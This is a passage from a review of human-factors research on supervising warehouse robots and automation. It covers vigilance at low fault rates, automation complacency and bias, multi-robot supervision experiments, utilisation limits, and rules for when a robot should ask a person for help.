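In the example shift in the previous section, the supervisor should refuse 2% of cases, about 13 out of 672. She would be right 98% of the time if she approved everything without looking, so her overall accuracy is a very poor measure of how well she checks.

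Some of the missed cases could come from a sensible strategy. In signal detection theory, an ideal observer refuses a case when

chance of this picture if the case is bad ÷ chance of it if the case is good > (share good ÷ share bad) × (cost of a needless refusal ÷ cost of a wrong approval)

When half the cases are bad and the two errors are equally serious, the right-hand side is 1. When 2% are bad, it rises to 49, and the observer approves many cases that look somewhat suspicious. The table shows the effect for an observer with a d′ of 2, assuming that impressions of good and bad cases follow normal distributions with equal spread.

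| Share of bad cases | Cost of a wrong approval | Bad cases missed | Good cases refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a needless refusal | 16% | 16% |
| 2% | Same as a needless refusal | 83% | 0.2% |
| 2% | Ten times a needless refusal | 42% | 3.6% |

The observer sees equally well in all three rows. In the second row, she would miss 11 of the 13 bad cases over the example shift and refuse one good case. In the third, she would miss five or six bad cases and refuse about 24 good ones. Warehouses can often accept those refusals, because an employee can quickly sort a good parcel from the reject bin. But the supervisor needs to know this, and a manager who criticises her for every needless refusal pushes her towards the second row.

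A deliberate trade-off is only part of the explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials. Their paper, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Habit can also contribute, because someone who repeatedly gives the same answer starts to give it faster and may press the button before finishing the search.

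Attempts to fix the problem have had limited success. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only inserting bursts of trials with many targets and feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal, although rarity still affected performance more than reward did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, examines inserted test cases, which a warehouse could copy by mixing known bad pictures into the queue. In breast screening, though, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

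How far this applies to a crew chief depends on what she has to do with the software. At present she usually has to choose an item herself, so she must look at the picture. If a tool suggested an item for her to confirm, most of her work would become approvals.

### Automation that misses some faults

Mackworth's participants had no automation to rely on. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults three flight tasks on one screen, one of them largely automated. Participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level. Software did most of the third task, which was to watch four gauges for readings that drifted off centre.

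Sixteen gauge faults occurred in every 10-minute block. When the software caught one, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds from the start of the fault to notice it and press a key. The software caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some participants and 9 for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions, and the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes.

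The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in every later one. After the fourth block, people with alternating reliability were catching more than 80% of the faults that the software missed. With constant reliability, detection stayed low. In the journal account, *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh report average detection rates of 82% for the alternating group and 33% for the constant group. When the software stopped working altogether, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

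The results ruled out several other explanations. Both groups had detected faults equally well when they watched the gauges without the software. They also performed equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the better group had not neglected those to watch the gauges. Among people using the constant software, those whose version missed seven faults in every block did no better than those whose version missed two.

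That last finding is hard to explain as excessive trust in excellent software, because the software missed seven faults in 16. The researchers suggested that people form an opinion of a device when they first use it and stop revising that opinion if the device keeps behaving the same way. The groups were small, so the experiment could also have missed a real difference between the two constant levels.

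### Why other tasks matter

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh also ran an experiment in which participants had only the gauges to watch. Participants caught nearly all the faults that the automation missed, whether its reliability was constant or varied. They could evidently see the faults, so the poor detection in the first experiment came from having other work to do.

Participants with only the gauges to monitor lost nothing by looking at them. For those with three tasks, every look at the gauges took time from the joystick, and the target visibly drifted off centre. Neglecting the gauges was less noticeable, because the computer corrected any fault the participant missed for 10 seconds, and the participant might never learn that it had happened. A warehouse supervisor gets similarly uneven feedback. She can see the queue grow when she ignores it, but she may never find out that a parcel was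 placed label face down, because it leaves on a truck.

In the other experiment in the 1992 report, automating one of the three tasks generally improved people's performance on the other two, although the benefit shrank with practice. Parasuraman and colleagues also inserted small lapses into the automated task and asked people afterwards what they had noticed. They recalled half of the lapses in joystick control, 40% of those in gauge monitoring and a quarter of those in fuel management. This suggests that people follow a complicated automated task less closely than a simple one, although recall is a rough measure because someone can notice a lapse and then forget it.

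### The attentional account

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explain both complacency and automation bias as effects of attention. Their account can be applied to a supervisor and the camera that shows where parcels land.

1. The supervisor starts with some tendency to leave the robot unchecked. It depends on her own attitudes, on how reliable and consistent the robot has been, and on how much other work she has.
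2. Requests arrive and compete for her attention. She looks at the placement camera less often, or glances at it without taking in what it shows.
3. The placements are nearly always correct, so nothing bad follows. Skipping the check seems justified, and she checks still less the next time.
4. The robot eventually places parcels label down. She does nothing because no alert sounded, or she confirms a wrong suggestion because she didn't compare it with the picture.
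5. If she learns of the error, her trust drops and she starts checking again. If the error goes unnoticed, step 3 continues.

This also suggests why simple practice does not remove complacency. Hours spent with a robot that works correctly mostly repeat step 3. The review concludes that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either, and that it occurred in teams as well as in individuals. Asking a second supervisor to confirm each approval therefore does not guarantee that errors will be caught, particularly if the second can see that the first has already approved.

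In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), experience considerably reduced the harm from bad advice but did not remove it. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced readers gave the right rating about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 45% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from about 80% to 20%.

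### Wrong advice and missing advice

Wickens and colleagues tested whether it is worse for a decision aid to give a wrong answer or to give none. Earlier comparisons were hard to interpret because people expected one kind of failure more than the other, so this study examined the first failure, when nobody expected either. Participants managed a simulated process plant and diagnosed its faults. Those with an aid first completed several trials in which it was always right. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group a wrong diagnosis and gave the other none. A control group worked without an aid.

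While the aid worked, people diagnosed faults faster and more accurately and had a lower workload. These gains reversed when the aid disappeared or gave wrong advice, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. People whose aid had disappeared took longer and lost some accuracy, which the researchers interpret as a sign of complacency.

Participants whose aid disappeared still knew that they had a fault to diagnose, like a supervisor who receives a request with no suggested pick. A silent robot fault gives the supervisor no such cue, so the experiment doesn't show that silent faults are less dangerous.

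The researchers recommend that an aid show when its confidence is low. Picking software that already calculates its confidence in each pick could display the figure beside its suggestion, so the supervisor could focus on the doubtful cases. The display would not help when the software mistakes two parcels for one and assigns high confidence to the result.

### How much to automate

Software can highlight the edges of parcels, recommend which parcel to pick, or pick one unless the supervisor objects. Each step gives the machine more of the work, which researchers call a higher degree of automation. In *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments to study the effects of raising that degree. Routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness was poorer and people performed worse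 when the automation failed. The harm was most likely to appear when a system went from helping people interpret information to choosing an action for them. In the parcel example, that is the step from highlighting edges to recommending a pick.

*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk at NASA (Wickens, 2021), compares the trade-off to a tree that does more damage when it falls if it has grown taller. The meta-analysis supports the direction of the effect, but warehouse managers need to know the effect's size to decide whether a tool is worthwhile.

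Suppose, for illustration, that a tool that recommends picks cuts handling time from 30 seconds to 20 but raises the share of bad cases the supervisor misses from 30% to 60%. Over 672 escalations, she would save 112 minutes of her shift and make about four more wrong approvals. The tool would save time overall only if each of those approvals caused less than about 28 minutes of lost time. A parcel that goes to the wrong chute might cause less than that, but a leaking bottle that stops a sorter would probably cause more.

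### Calibrating trust

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They also describe trust by its resolution, which is how much it changes when the automation's ability changes, and its specificity, which is how closely it attaches to one component or one moment. A supervisor whose trust is highly specific might trust an arm's grip but not its camera, or trust the arm in the morning but not after a new delivery.

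The participants with constant reliability in the 1992 experiment seem to have had poor trust resolution, because they detected about as few faults with bad software as with good. But the researchers didn't measure trust directly, and trust often correlates only weakly with behaviour. Counting how often supervisors open an arm's placement camera would therefore be better evidence that they check the arm than a survey in which they say they distrust it.

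According to Lee and See, people base trust on how well automation performs, how it works and what its designers intended it to do. Past performance alone gives a supervisor little warning of problems in new situations. If she knows that an arm finds parcels by their visible edges, she can predict trouble with clear shrink-wrap before the arm has failed on any. Trust also affects the evidence she gets later, because a supervisor who overrides every suggestion never finds out how many were right.

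### Is "complacency" a fair word?

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, objected that missing a fault does not prove complacency. A person monitoring several instruments can look at only one at a time and should look least often at those that rarely need attention. Even an ideal observer will miss a fault that appears and disappears while she is looking at another instrument. To establish complacency, researchers would have to work out how often a person should check each instrument and show that she checked less often than that.

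The 1992 experiment is open to this objection. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks because the gauges were automated, but also required them to catch any faults the software missed. Participants who rarely looked at the gauges were arguably following instructions. The researchers recorded which faults participants caught, but not where they looked.

However, a sensible division of attention does not easily explain the results. The alternating software caught 72% of faults on average, between the two constant levels of 56% and 87.5%. If people had matched their checking to the risk, the alternating group should have had intermediate detection rates. Instead, its rates were far higher than those of both constant groups, with no measurable loss on the other tasks. The constant groups could apparently have checked more without doing much worse on those tasks.

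Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) answered the objection more directly in *Misuse of automated decision aids*. They listed the information needed to verify each of an aid's diagnoses, then recorded which items participants opened. On average, participants opened fewer items than they needed. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked more than people who had only heard that it could fail. Moray and Inagaki's supporters could still reply that full verification is not always worth the time, since a person who verifies everything gains little from having an aid. Whether the incomplete checking was unreasonable depends on how serious an error would be.

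The dispute matters when someone investigates a failure, such as the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. Calling the operator complacent suggests that she should have tried harder, but Mackworth found that urging people to try harder does not work. If a supervisor missed a torn belt, a manager could first calculate how often she would have had to look at that arm to catch it, and whether 84 escalations an hour left her enough time.

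### From a two-hour experiment to an eight-hour shift

The people in the 1992 experiment spent two hours with the software, in half-hour sessions, while a supervisor may work with the same robot arms for months. The software also failed far more often than a warehouse would tolerate, leaving 12 to 42 faults an hour for a person to catch. The rare-target studies suggest that a supervisor who meets one silent fault in a shift would do worse, and Parasuraman and colleagues expected complacency to limit performance even with software that was 99% to 100% reliable.

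Long shifts bring sleep loss as well. *The vigilance decrement* summarises studies in which losing part of a night's sleep had moderate to large effects on a simple reaction-time test lasting 10 minutes or less. Most volunteers in vigilance experiments have not just worked a week of night shifts, so their results may overestimate how well people who have would perform.

The supervisor has other advantages over laboratory participants. She can take breaks, and she often gets feedback, because she may see a robot arm fail after she gives it a bad answer. She also knows what a normal scene looks like and could lose her job if she performs badly. But the radar operators whose missed submarines prompted Mackworth's research were also trained and highly motivated.

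A crew chief's experience probably helps with some cases more than others. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes how Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they recognised a target almost without effort. Their detection then stayed stable throughout a watch, while detection declined in tasks that still required deliberate effort. A crew chief sees several hundred requests in a shift and could soon recognise an empty container that easily. She may see a torn belt only a few times a year, so she would get that much practice only if the warehouse staged the fault or showed her recordings of it.

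## Experiments on supervising several robots and answering their requests

A supervisor of several robots has to turn from one machine to another, work out what has happened there and then return to the first. The laboratory experiments on vigilance and automation tested little of this, because each participant watched the same set of instruments or pictures throughout. Researchers studying drones, mobile robots and automated cars have tested it more directly, though mostly with simulated machines, inexperienced operators and sessions of a few minutes.

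### The parts of a response

To respond to a robot, a supervisor has to notice its request, switch from her current task, understand the scene, decide what to do, and return to her task. Waiting time includes noticing, and handling time consists of switching, understanding and deciding. Returning to her task counts toward neither, but it still takes her attention.

A supervisor can notice a request almost immediately if it arrives with a beep, but when nothing signals the problem, noticing it can take up most of the response time. In Cummings and Mitchell's aircraft experiment, problems went unnoticed for more than three times as long as it took to handle one.

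A Plus One crew chief, who sees a single still picture, takes about 6 seconds to understand it and decide what to do. Drivers who take back control from an automated car need a similar time, but their times vary much more. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 people in a driving simulator without an emergency, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. Those who were busy with another task responded more slowly and less consistently. All the drivers were already in the car with the road in front of them, whereas a remote supervisor may have to work out which robot she is looking at and where it is.

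Switching and returning are harder to time, because nothing on the screen marks when a person's attention has moved. A log that starts timing when the supervisor clicks on a picture could miss a few seconds, which matter in a busy queue. In the example shift, 5 extra seconds per escalation more than doubled the mean wait.

### An average of 161 seconds

Remote driving takes much longer than judging a picture. *Attention and Communication* (Nickerson and Skiena, 2005) cites a mean of 161 seconds per intervention. The figure comes from *Evaluation of Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (Scholtz, Antonishek and Young, 2003), a workshop paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The 161 seconds therefore probably include driving the vehicle out of trouble as well as deciding how to do it.

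Nickerson and Skiena warned against generalising from one study and noted that a better interface might shorten the time. They used the figure to show how delays accumulate. If four vehicles need help at once, the last one waits just over 8 minutes while the operator deals with the other three.

If escalations in the example shift took the same average time, with six an hour from each robot, three robots would take up about 80% of the supervisor's time, and four would need more time than she has. At 30 seconds per escalation, she could handle 14 robots at 70% utilisation. A firm therefore needs separate estimates for picking arms that need a click and mobile robots that need steering.

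The time needed to understand a scene may also depend on where the robot is. *Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (Scholtz, Antonishek and Young, 2004), a field study from the following year, compared interventions in arid and wooded terrain and analysed how long operators needed to gain situation awareness in each.

Nickerson and Skiena looked for ways to prevent several vehicles from needing a driver at once. If planners know which stretches of a route require human control, they can stagger the vehicles so that only one is in such a stretch at a time. Where those stretches made up 30% of the route, the fan-out formula predicted 3.3 vehicles per operator. In simulations, staggering achieved the equivalent of 2.8 vehicles on separate routes and 2.3 on a shared one. A warehouse could do the same for mobile robots that always need help at a particular doorway, but not for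 unpredictable problems such as a burst box.

They also suggested that one supervisor watch many vehicles and assign each intervention to the next free operator, as a call centre does. That way, someone would still be watching the other vehicles during a long intervention.

### Interruptions from inside and outside the task

Answering one robot interrupts a supervisor's watch over the others, and so does a message from a colleague. Dahiya, Cai and colleagues compared these two kinds of interruption in *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, with 39 participants who had never used a robot-monitoring interface. About half watched video from four mobile robots and the rest watched nine. The robots drove through a building and sometimes stopped, circled on the spot or turned from side to side. When participants noticed such a fault, they selected the robot and pressed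 a button that set it going again. Each robot was faulty about 30% of the time.

Every participant completed three rounds, each with 2 minutes of monitoring. One round had no interruptions. In another, a notification appeared after 15 to 40 seconds of monitoring and led to a fault-correction task, in which they watched a video of a possibly faulty robot and answered questions about it. In the third, the notification led to a message of up to 85 characters, which they had to retype and send to a colleague.

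The number of robots strongly affected performance. Most participants with four robots reported more than 70% of the faults, and those with nine reported a smaller share. Neither kind of interruption had a detectable effect on the share of faults reported or on response time.

However, the response times did not capture all the harm an interruption can do. If a fault began while a participant was answering questions or typing, the researchers started timing only when that person returned to monitoring. In a warehouse, a belt that tears while the supervisor is busy elsewhere causes trouble from the moment it tears. Dahiya and colleagues also point out that participants could recognise each fault from what the robot was doing at the time, so they had little to forget when interrupted. A supervisor interrupted while working out why three arms have stopped could lose track of what they had already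 worked out.

Interruptions did make the work feel harder, as measured by the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate such things as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Overall, participants reported a higher workload with fault correction than with no interruptions, and a still higher one with messages. Among those with nine robots, though, the increase from fault correction alone was not statistically significant. On a 20-point scale, participants rated switching to a message as 2.8 points harder than switching to fault correction, and returning from a message as 3.2 points harder.

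A likely reason is that correcting a fault keeps a person's mind on robots. She looks at similar video and asks similar questions about it, so she has less to set aside and less to recall afterwards. The researchers compare this to cognitive load theory, which distinguishes the mental effort a task requires from unrelated effort. But the two interruptions also differed in what people had to do. Participants may have disliked retyping a message because it was tedious, not because it was unrelated to the robots, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

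Dahiya and colleagues recommend postponing unrelated interruptions and perhaps assigning monitoring and fault correction to different people. A warehouse could hold a message about next week's shifts until the queue is empty, but not a call about a blocked aisle, which interrupts the supervisor just as much.

### Alerts that draw attention to the list

In *Show Me What's Wrong* (2024), Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues at Aalborg University in Denmark tested how warnings affect people new to supervising robots. They recruited 22 people, mostly students, and excluded one who watched the robots without intervening. Each participant completed four 2.5-minute sessions, with three or six simulated robots and with or without warnings.

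The robots followed back-and-forth paths across a map. Every five seconds, one of them began to veer off its path. If the participant didn't redirect it within six seconds, it either returned to its path on its own or stopped completely. In the sessions with warnings, an orange icon marked the straying robot in a list beside the map. In the other sessions, participants had to spot it on the map.

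Warnings helped more when participants supervised six robots than when they supervised three. With six robots, the median number of complete stops fell from two per session to none, and participants redirected straying robots about 2.1 seconds sooner on average. With three robots, they redirected them about 1 second sooner, and the number of stops did not differ significantly.

More than half of the participants also said that when warnings were on, they watched the list and used the map mainly to send robots back to their paths. One said that attending to each warning made them lose sight of the other robots. Bahodi and colleagues concluded that the design could weaken situation awareness, but they relied on interviews and did not track eye movements or test what participants knew about the other robots.

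These participants learned within minutes to ignore the map, which didn't hurt their performance because a warning appeared every time a robot strayed. A warehouse supervisor with the same habit would miss torn belts and misplaced parcels that trigger no alert. Leaving out an occasional warning would have tested how much the habit could hurt performance.

When participants supervised six robots without warnings, the robots corrected themselves in a median of 18% of the episodes in which they strayed, compared with a median of zero in the other three conditions. A few participants had deliberately left the robots to recover, while others had been too slow to step in. A warehouse that counts unaided recoveries could therefore mistake an overloaded supervisor for one who rightly trusts the robots.

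Participants also rated the robots as more capable when there were six instead of three. Every session had the same total number of faults, so each robot strayed half as often when there were six. A supervisor who judges each robot arm by how often it interrupts her may likewise trust the arms more as their number grows, even though the total number of faults has not fallen.

Asking people whether they can cope may not reveal the problem. Two-thirds of the participants said that no session was unmanageable, although more robots stopped when participants had to watch six without warnings.

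### When an expected alert does not appear

In a later experiment, leaving out an alert made people intervene more often. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, had 24 people watch video from three, five, seven and nine automated vehicles, for 15 minutes each. Participants only had to decide whether a stopped vehicle needed help and, if so, hand it to another operator. Each video had a coloured border, a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stationary, and a short text giving the reason for the stop.

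The border usually turned from green to amber after a vehicle had stood still for 10 seconds. The researchers had told participants that amber meant the stop was probably temporary. Once in each session, they left the border unchanged during a long stop. Participants then intervened more often, both when the vehicle needed help and when it did not. The researchers had expected them to miss more of the vehicles that needed help.

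Bogg and Birrell suggest that people feel uneasy about an unexplained stop and prefer acting to waiting, and that the amber border reassured them. The colours may also have contributed, because participants had learned that green meant a moving vehicle, so a green border around a stationary one looked like a fault. The stops without an alert also came at the end of a vehicle's video, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to the missing alert alone.

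Participants intervened more often during long stops, whether or not they needed to. More than half of all unnecessary interventions came during passenger pick-ups and drop-offs, which lasted about 45 seconds on average in those cases. Many participants said they could not tell how such stops were progressing, and one became more inclined to suspect a malfunction the longer they went without an update. Supervisors could make the same mistake when a mobile robot is waiting for a lift, and a message such as "waiting for lift, two ahead" might prevent it.

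The text messages influenced participants most. Participants intervened 92% of the time when the vehicle requested help and held back 94% of the time when it did not. Relying on the messages saves effort if they are accurate, but people who follow them this closely would probably leave a robot alone if its software wrongly reported a routine stop.

### Up to four requests at once

Several requests can arrive together even when robots rarely need help. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, studied this situation with simulated automated cars that had reached road works and could not continue alone. Their 23 participants were aged 18 to 28 and had no experience of remote control. One to four cars requested help at once, and participants had 120 seconds to get them all through. Participants could guide one car at a time while watching a second.

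Participants guided the cars by clicking a series of points, drawing a path with the mouse, or choosing from up to three paths that the software suggested. Each person tried every combination of method and number of requests once, for a total of 30 requests.

As the number of requests grew, participants missed more of them, and the increase was steepest when they had to answer by drawing. Mean workload, on a 20-point scale, rose from 5.5 with one request to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. It varied nearly as much with the method of answering, from 6.1 when participants chose a suggested path to 8.0 when they clicked points and 9.7 when they drew.

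Extra requests led to worse driving as well as missed requests. Cars strayed 17% to 34% farther from the middle of their lanes over the route with two to four requests than with one.

Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be suitable and that two may be ideal, because they report that satisfaction peaked at two. However, their published scores show greater satisfaction with one request, which averaged −0.86, than with two, which averaged 0.47, on a scale where lower scores meant greater satisfaction. The workload and driving results also favour one request.

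Choosing from suggestions was the best method partly because at least one suggested path was always good. The study therefore could not measure how often participants would have accepted a wrong suggestion when every option was bad. The researchers recommend keeping the point-clicking method available for such cases. A warehouse tool that suggests picks would similarly need a quick way for the supervisor to reject them all.

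The participants were also fresh and knew that a request was coming. A supervisor who takes 30 seconds per case would need the full 120 seconds to answer four requests, not counting the time to switch between them. In the example shift, a change of packaging could lead to 14 requests.

### How experience changes when people step in

Some robots get into difficulty without requesting help, and the supervisor has to decide whether to wait or intervene. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied this decision with 27 people, classed as 11 novices, 11 intermediates and 5 experienced operators. Each watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once per tunnel by marking a place for the robot to go. The simulation stopped once they did, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much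 ground the robot would have covered.

Novices stepped in earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, usually because they saw the robot stop, approach an obstacle or return to an area it had already covered. The other two groups waited until closer to the point where the researchers had planned for the robot to fail. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was against a wall because it sometimes freed itself in that time.

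Waiting tended to go with better results. The robot explored more ground after interventions by experienced or intermediate operators than after interventions by novices or when left alone. Novices' interventions made no significant difference compared with leaving the robot alone. Novices sometimes pointed the robot in an unhelpful direction, such as into a narrow tunnel where it would struggle. In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better without any human help.

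Among the 19 people who answered the question, novices nevertheless rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for experienced operators and 4.2 for intermediates. A manager who relies on a new supervisor's confidence to decide when she is ready to work alone could therefore be badly misled.

These results are tentative, partly because there were only five experienced operators. Each participant contributed four interventions, but the timing analysis treated all 108 as if they came from different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The limit of one intervention per tunnel also penalised early action, because a novice who stepped in too soon could not correct the mistake later.

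Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help rather than having to judge for themselves when it was needed. Picking arms already ask for help when a grip fails or the software's confidence is low, so supervisors have less need to judge how long to wait in those cases. That judgment matters more when an arm keeps trying to pick up the same awkward parcel. A supervisor who steps in after the first miss spends time on picks that would have succeeded on the second try, while one who has learned how the arm usually performs can wait a few more seconds.

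### The 70% guideline

An important source for the 70% guideline that Cummings and Mitchell cited is Cummings and Guerlain's *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). In their experiment, 42 US Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three performance measures and had poorer situation awareness. The researchers concluded that 70% utilisation was a valid threshold for predicting a large fall in performance. They noted that air traffic controllers similarly did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11.

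The experiment supports the idea that performance falls when an operator gets too busy, but it does not show exactly where the limit is. Participants handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles, so the fall could have begun anywhere between 12 and 16. More missiles also gave participants more to keep track of, not just more to do, so a supervisor who is busy 80% of the time with three robots might cope better than one who is equally busy with 20.

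Some of the fall may also come from queueing. David Schmidt applied queueing theory to air traffic controllers' workload in 1978. In the example shift, the mean wait nearly quadruples between 70% and 90% utilisation. If scores depend partly on acting in time, they will drop in this range even if people think as clearly and work as quickly as before.

For a warehouse, 70% utilisation is therefore a reasonable starting point for planning, but not an established human limit. If the firm is mainly concerned about delays, it can get a more specific answer by putting its own handling times and longest acceptable wait into the queueing formula. If it is concerned about errors, it would have to compare how often supervisors make wrong decisions at different levels of utilisation. Staying below 70% also doesn't prevent a supervisor from having too little to do.

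### One commander and 100 robots

The largest fleet in this research was used in a military exercise. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) firmly conclude that one person can. They studied the final field exercise of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The exercise took place at an urban training site at Fort Campbell in November 2021. One person at a time, called the swarm commander, directed small ground vehicles and drones through a virtual-reality headset. Simulated vehicles could join the real ones, and the commander controlled both in the same way.

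An algorithm estimated the commander's workload from five components: cognitive, visual, speech, auditory and physical. The visual component came from a model and the other four from recorded measurements. The algorithm classed the commander as overloaded in about 390 of 12,181 usable estimates (3.2%). Adams and colleagues also report that workload frequently crossed the overload threshold, which is consistent with the low percentage if each episode was short. The commanders still completed their missions.

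The thousands of estimates come from only two people, both trained members of the team that developed the system. Relying on a model for visual workload is another weakness, because the commander worked mostly by looking at a three-dimensional display. The workload estimates also don't measure whether decisions were right. If the same 3.2% applied to an 8-hour warehouse shift, the supervisor would be overloaded for about 15 minutes. That might do little harm if the minutes were scattered, but a great deal if they all fell during a surge.

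The commander's job also differed from a warehouse supervisor's. Before each mission, the team planned it in several phases and rehearsed the plan in simulation. The commander then launched all or part of the plan, or gave a group order such as surveying the outside of a building. Software selected suitable vehicles near the building, and each vehicle planned its own route. When a drone's battery ran low, another could replace it automatically. A single order could therefore keep many robots busy, and the commander did not necessarily have to make a decision when one robot was lost.

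The designers also simplified recognition by representing hazards, civilians and targets with printed tags that the vehicles' software could easily read. Warehouse robots, by contrast, often escalate because their software cannot recognise what is in front of them.

A supervisor can't answer such requests with one group order, because each concerns a particular parcel. A hundred picking arms that each escalated six times an hour would send 600 requests an hour. Answering them at 30 seconds each would take five hours of work, so five people would have to work without a break to keep up.

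Group orders could still help in a surge. If a supplier's new wrapping stops 14 arms, a supervisor who recognises the cause could send all of that supplier's cartons to a manual station with one instruction instead of answering 14 requests. She would need software that lets her select cartons by supplier. She would also need to be right about the cause, because a mistaken order would divert all of those cartons needlessly.

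## Simulations and trials of when a robot should ask for help

The number of requests a supervisor gets depends partly on the rule for when a robot asks for help, which a warehouse can change more easily than how fast a person thinks. Researchers have tested several of these rules, as well as rules for choosing which robot to help first. Most of the tests were simulations in which the person answers correctly and never gets tired.

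### Two thresholds

A robot can ask for help when its software puts the risk of a bad pick above a threshold. A low threshold sends the supervisor too many requests, but raising it lets more errors through.

In a hypothetical 8-hour shift, 14 arms set doubtful items aside and keep working, and each escalation takes 30 seconds. The software estimates a risk above 20% for 336 picks, of which 100 are bad, and a risk between 5% and 20% for another 560, of which 56 are bad. It rates all the other picks as safe, but 20 of them are bad too. Uncaught errors are the bad picks that no robot escalates plus those that the supervisor wrongly approves.

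| Robot asks when risk exceeds | Escalations | Utilisation | Mean wait | Bad picks never escalated | Uncaught errors if she misses 30% | Uncaught errors if she misses 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 336 | 35% | 16 seconds | 76 | 106 | 136 |
| 5% | 896 | 93% | 7 minutes | 20 | 67 | 114 |

If the supervisor misses 30% of bad cases at either threshold, the lower one prevents 39 more errors but takes another 280 minutes of her time, or about 7 minutes per error, leaving her almost no spare time. If the rush makes her miss 60% of bad cases, 114 errors get through, compared with 106 at the higher threshold. The lower threshold reduces errors only if she misses less than about 55% of bad cases. Bad cases also fall from 30% of her requests to 17%, and people tend to miss targets more often when they are rarer.

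Neither threshold catches the 20 bad picks that the software rates as safe. Catching those would require better risk estimates or a separate check, such as Plus One's second camera.

A firm can also change the threshold during the day. Wang, Liu and Wang, whose model is described below, cite the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, which can adjust its automated customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staff are scarce. A warehouse could do the same during a surge in requests for help. But if unfamiliar packaging caused the surge, the software's risk estimates might be least reliable when the robots were asking for help less often.

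### Learning when help works

A risk threshold doesn't account for whether a person's help would solve the problem. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained software to predict this for a robot exploring unfamiliar ground. A person helps the robot by marking a place for it to go. The training data came from 134 simulated runs collected for the group's earlier study of novice and experienced operators.

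The software uses the robot's recent speed, movement and progress, the time since its last alert, and a map of nearby obstacles to estimate how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after a person intervened. It then compares the long-run value of asking for help with that of carrying on.

The researchers defined that value with a points system. The robot gains a point whenever it explores new ground and loses one when it does not. It gains between 6 and 11 points for an alert that leads to useful help, depending on how much new ground it then explores. It loses a point for an alert if the help achieves nothing, or if nobody responds and the robot makes progress anyway. The system therefore penalizes useless alerts but not useful ones, however busy the person is.

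In 100 simulated runs, half with users modelled on experts and half on novices, robots explored more area with the learned policy than with a fixed rule that sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. The explored area rose from 199 to 232 square metres with expert-like users and from 190 to 217 with novice-like users. A simpler rule that applied cut-offs to the two predictions achieved more than half of each gain, so a warehouse might not need the full system to benefit. The simulated users responded instantly, so the simulations did not include the wait for a busy supervisor.

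Twenty people, mostly novices, then each supervised one real four-legged robot outdoors in three 10-minute sessions. They also checked pictures of objects the robot had detected.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
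| Recovery time after an alert (seconds) | – | 14 | 11 |

The differences in area, alerts and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in recovery time and trust in the robot were not.

Even with the learned policy, one robot sent about 64 alerts an hour, more than ten times the rate in the example shift. If each alert had occupied the person for the whole recovery time, the robot would have taken up about 20% of their time, compared with about 40% under the fixed rule. That suggests a fan-out of about five robots instead of two or three. However, nobody in the study supervised more than one robot, and Jiang and colleagues leave for future work the problem of robots competing for a person's attention. The points system gives a robot no incentive to hold back an alert when another robot's problem is more urgent.

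Participants said the alerts reduced their need to watch the robot, especially while they were checking pictures. This helps as long as the robot asks for help when it should. The study did not test whether people who relied on the alerts noticed failures that triggered no alert, and its sessions were too short to show the effects of a long shift.

### Putting a price on a person's time

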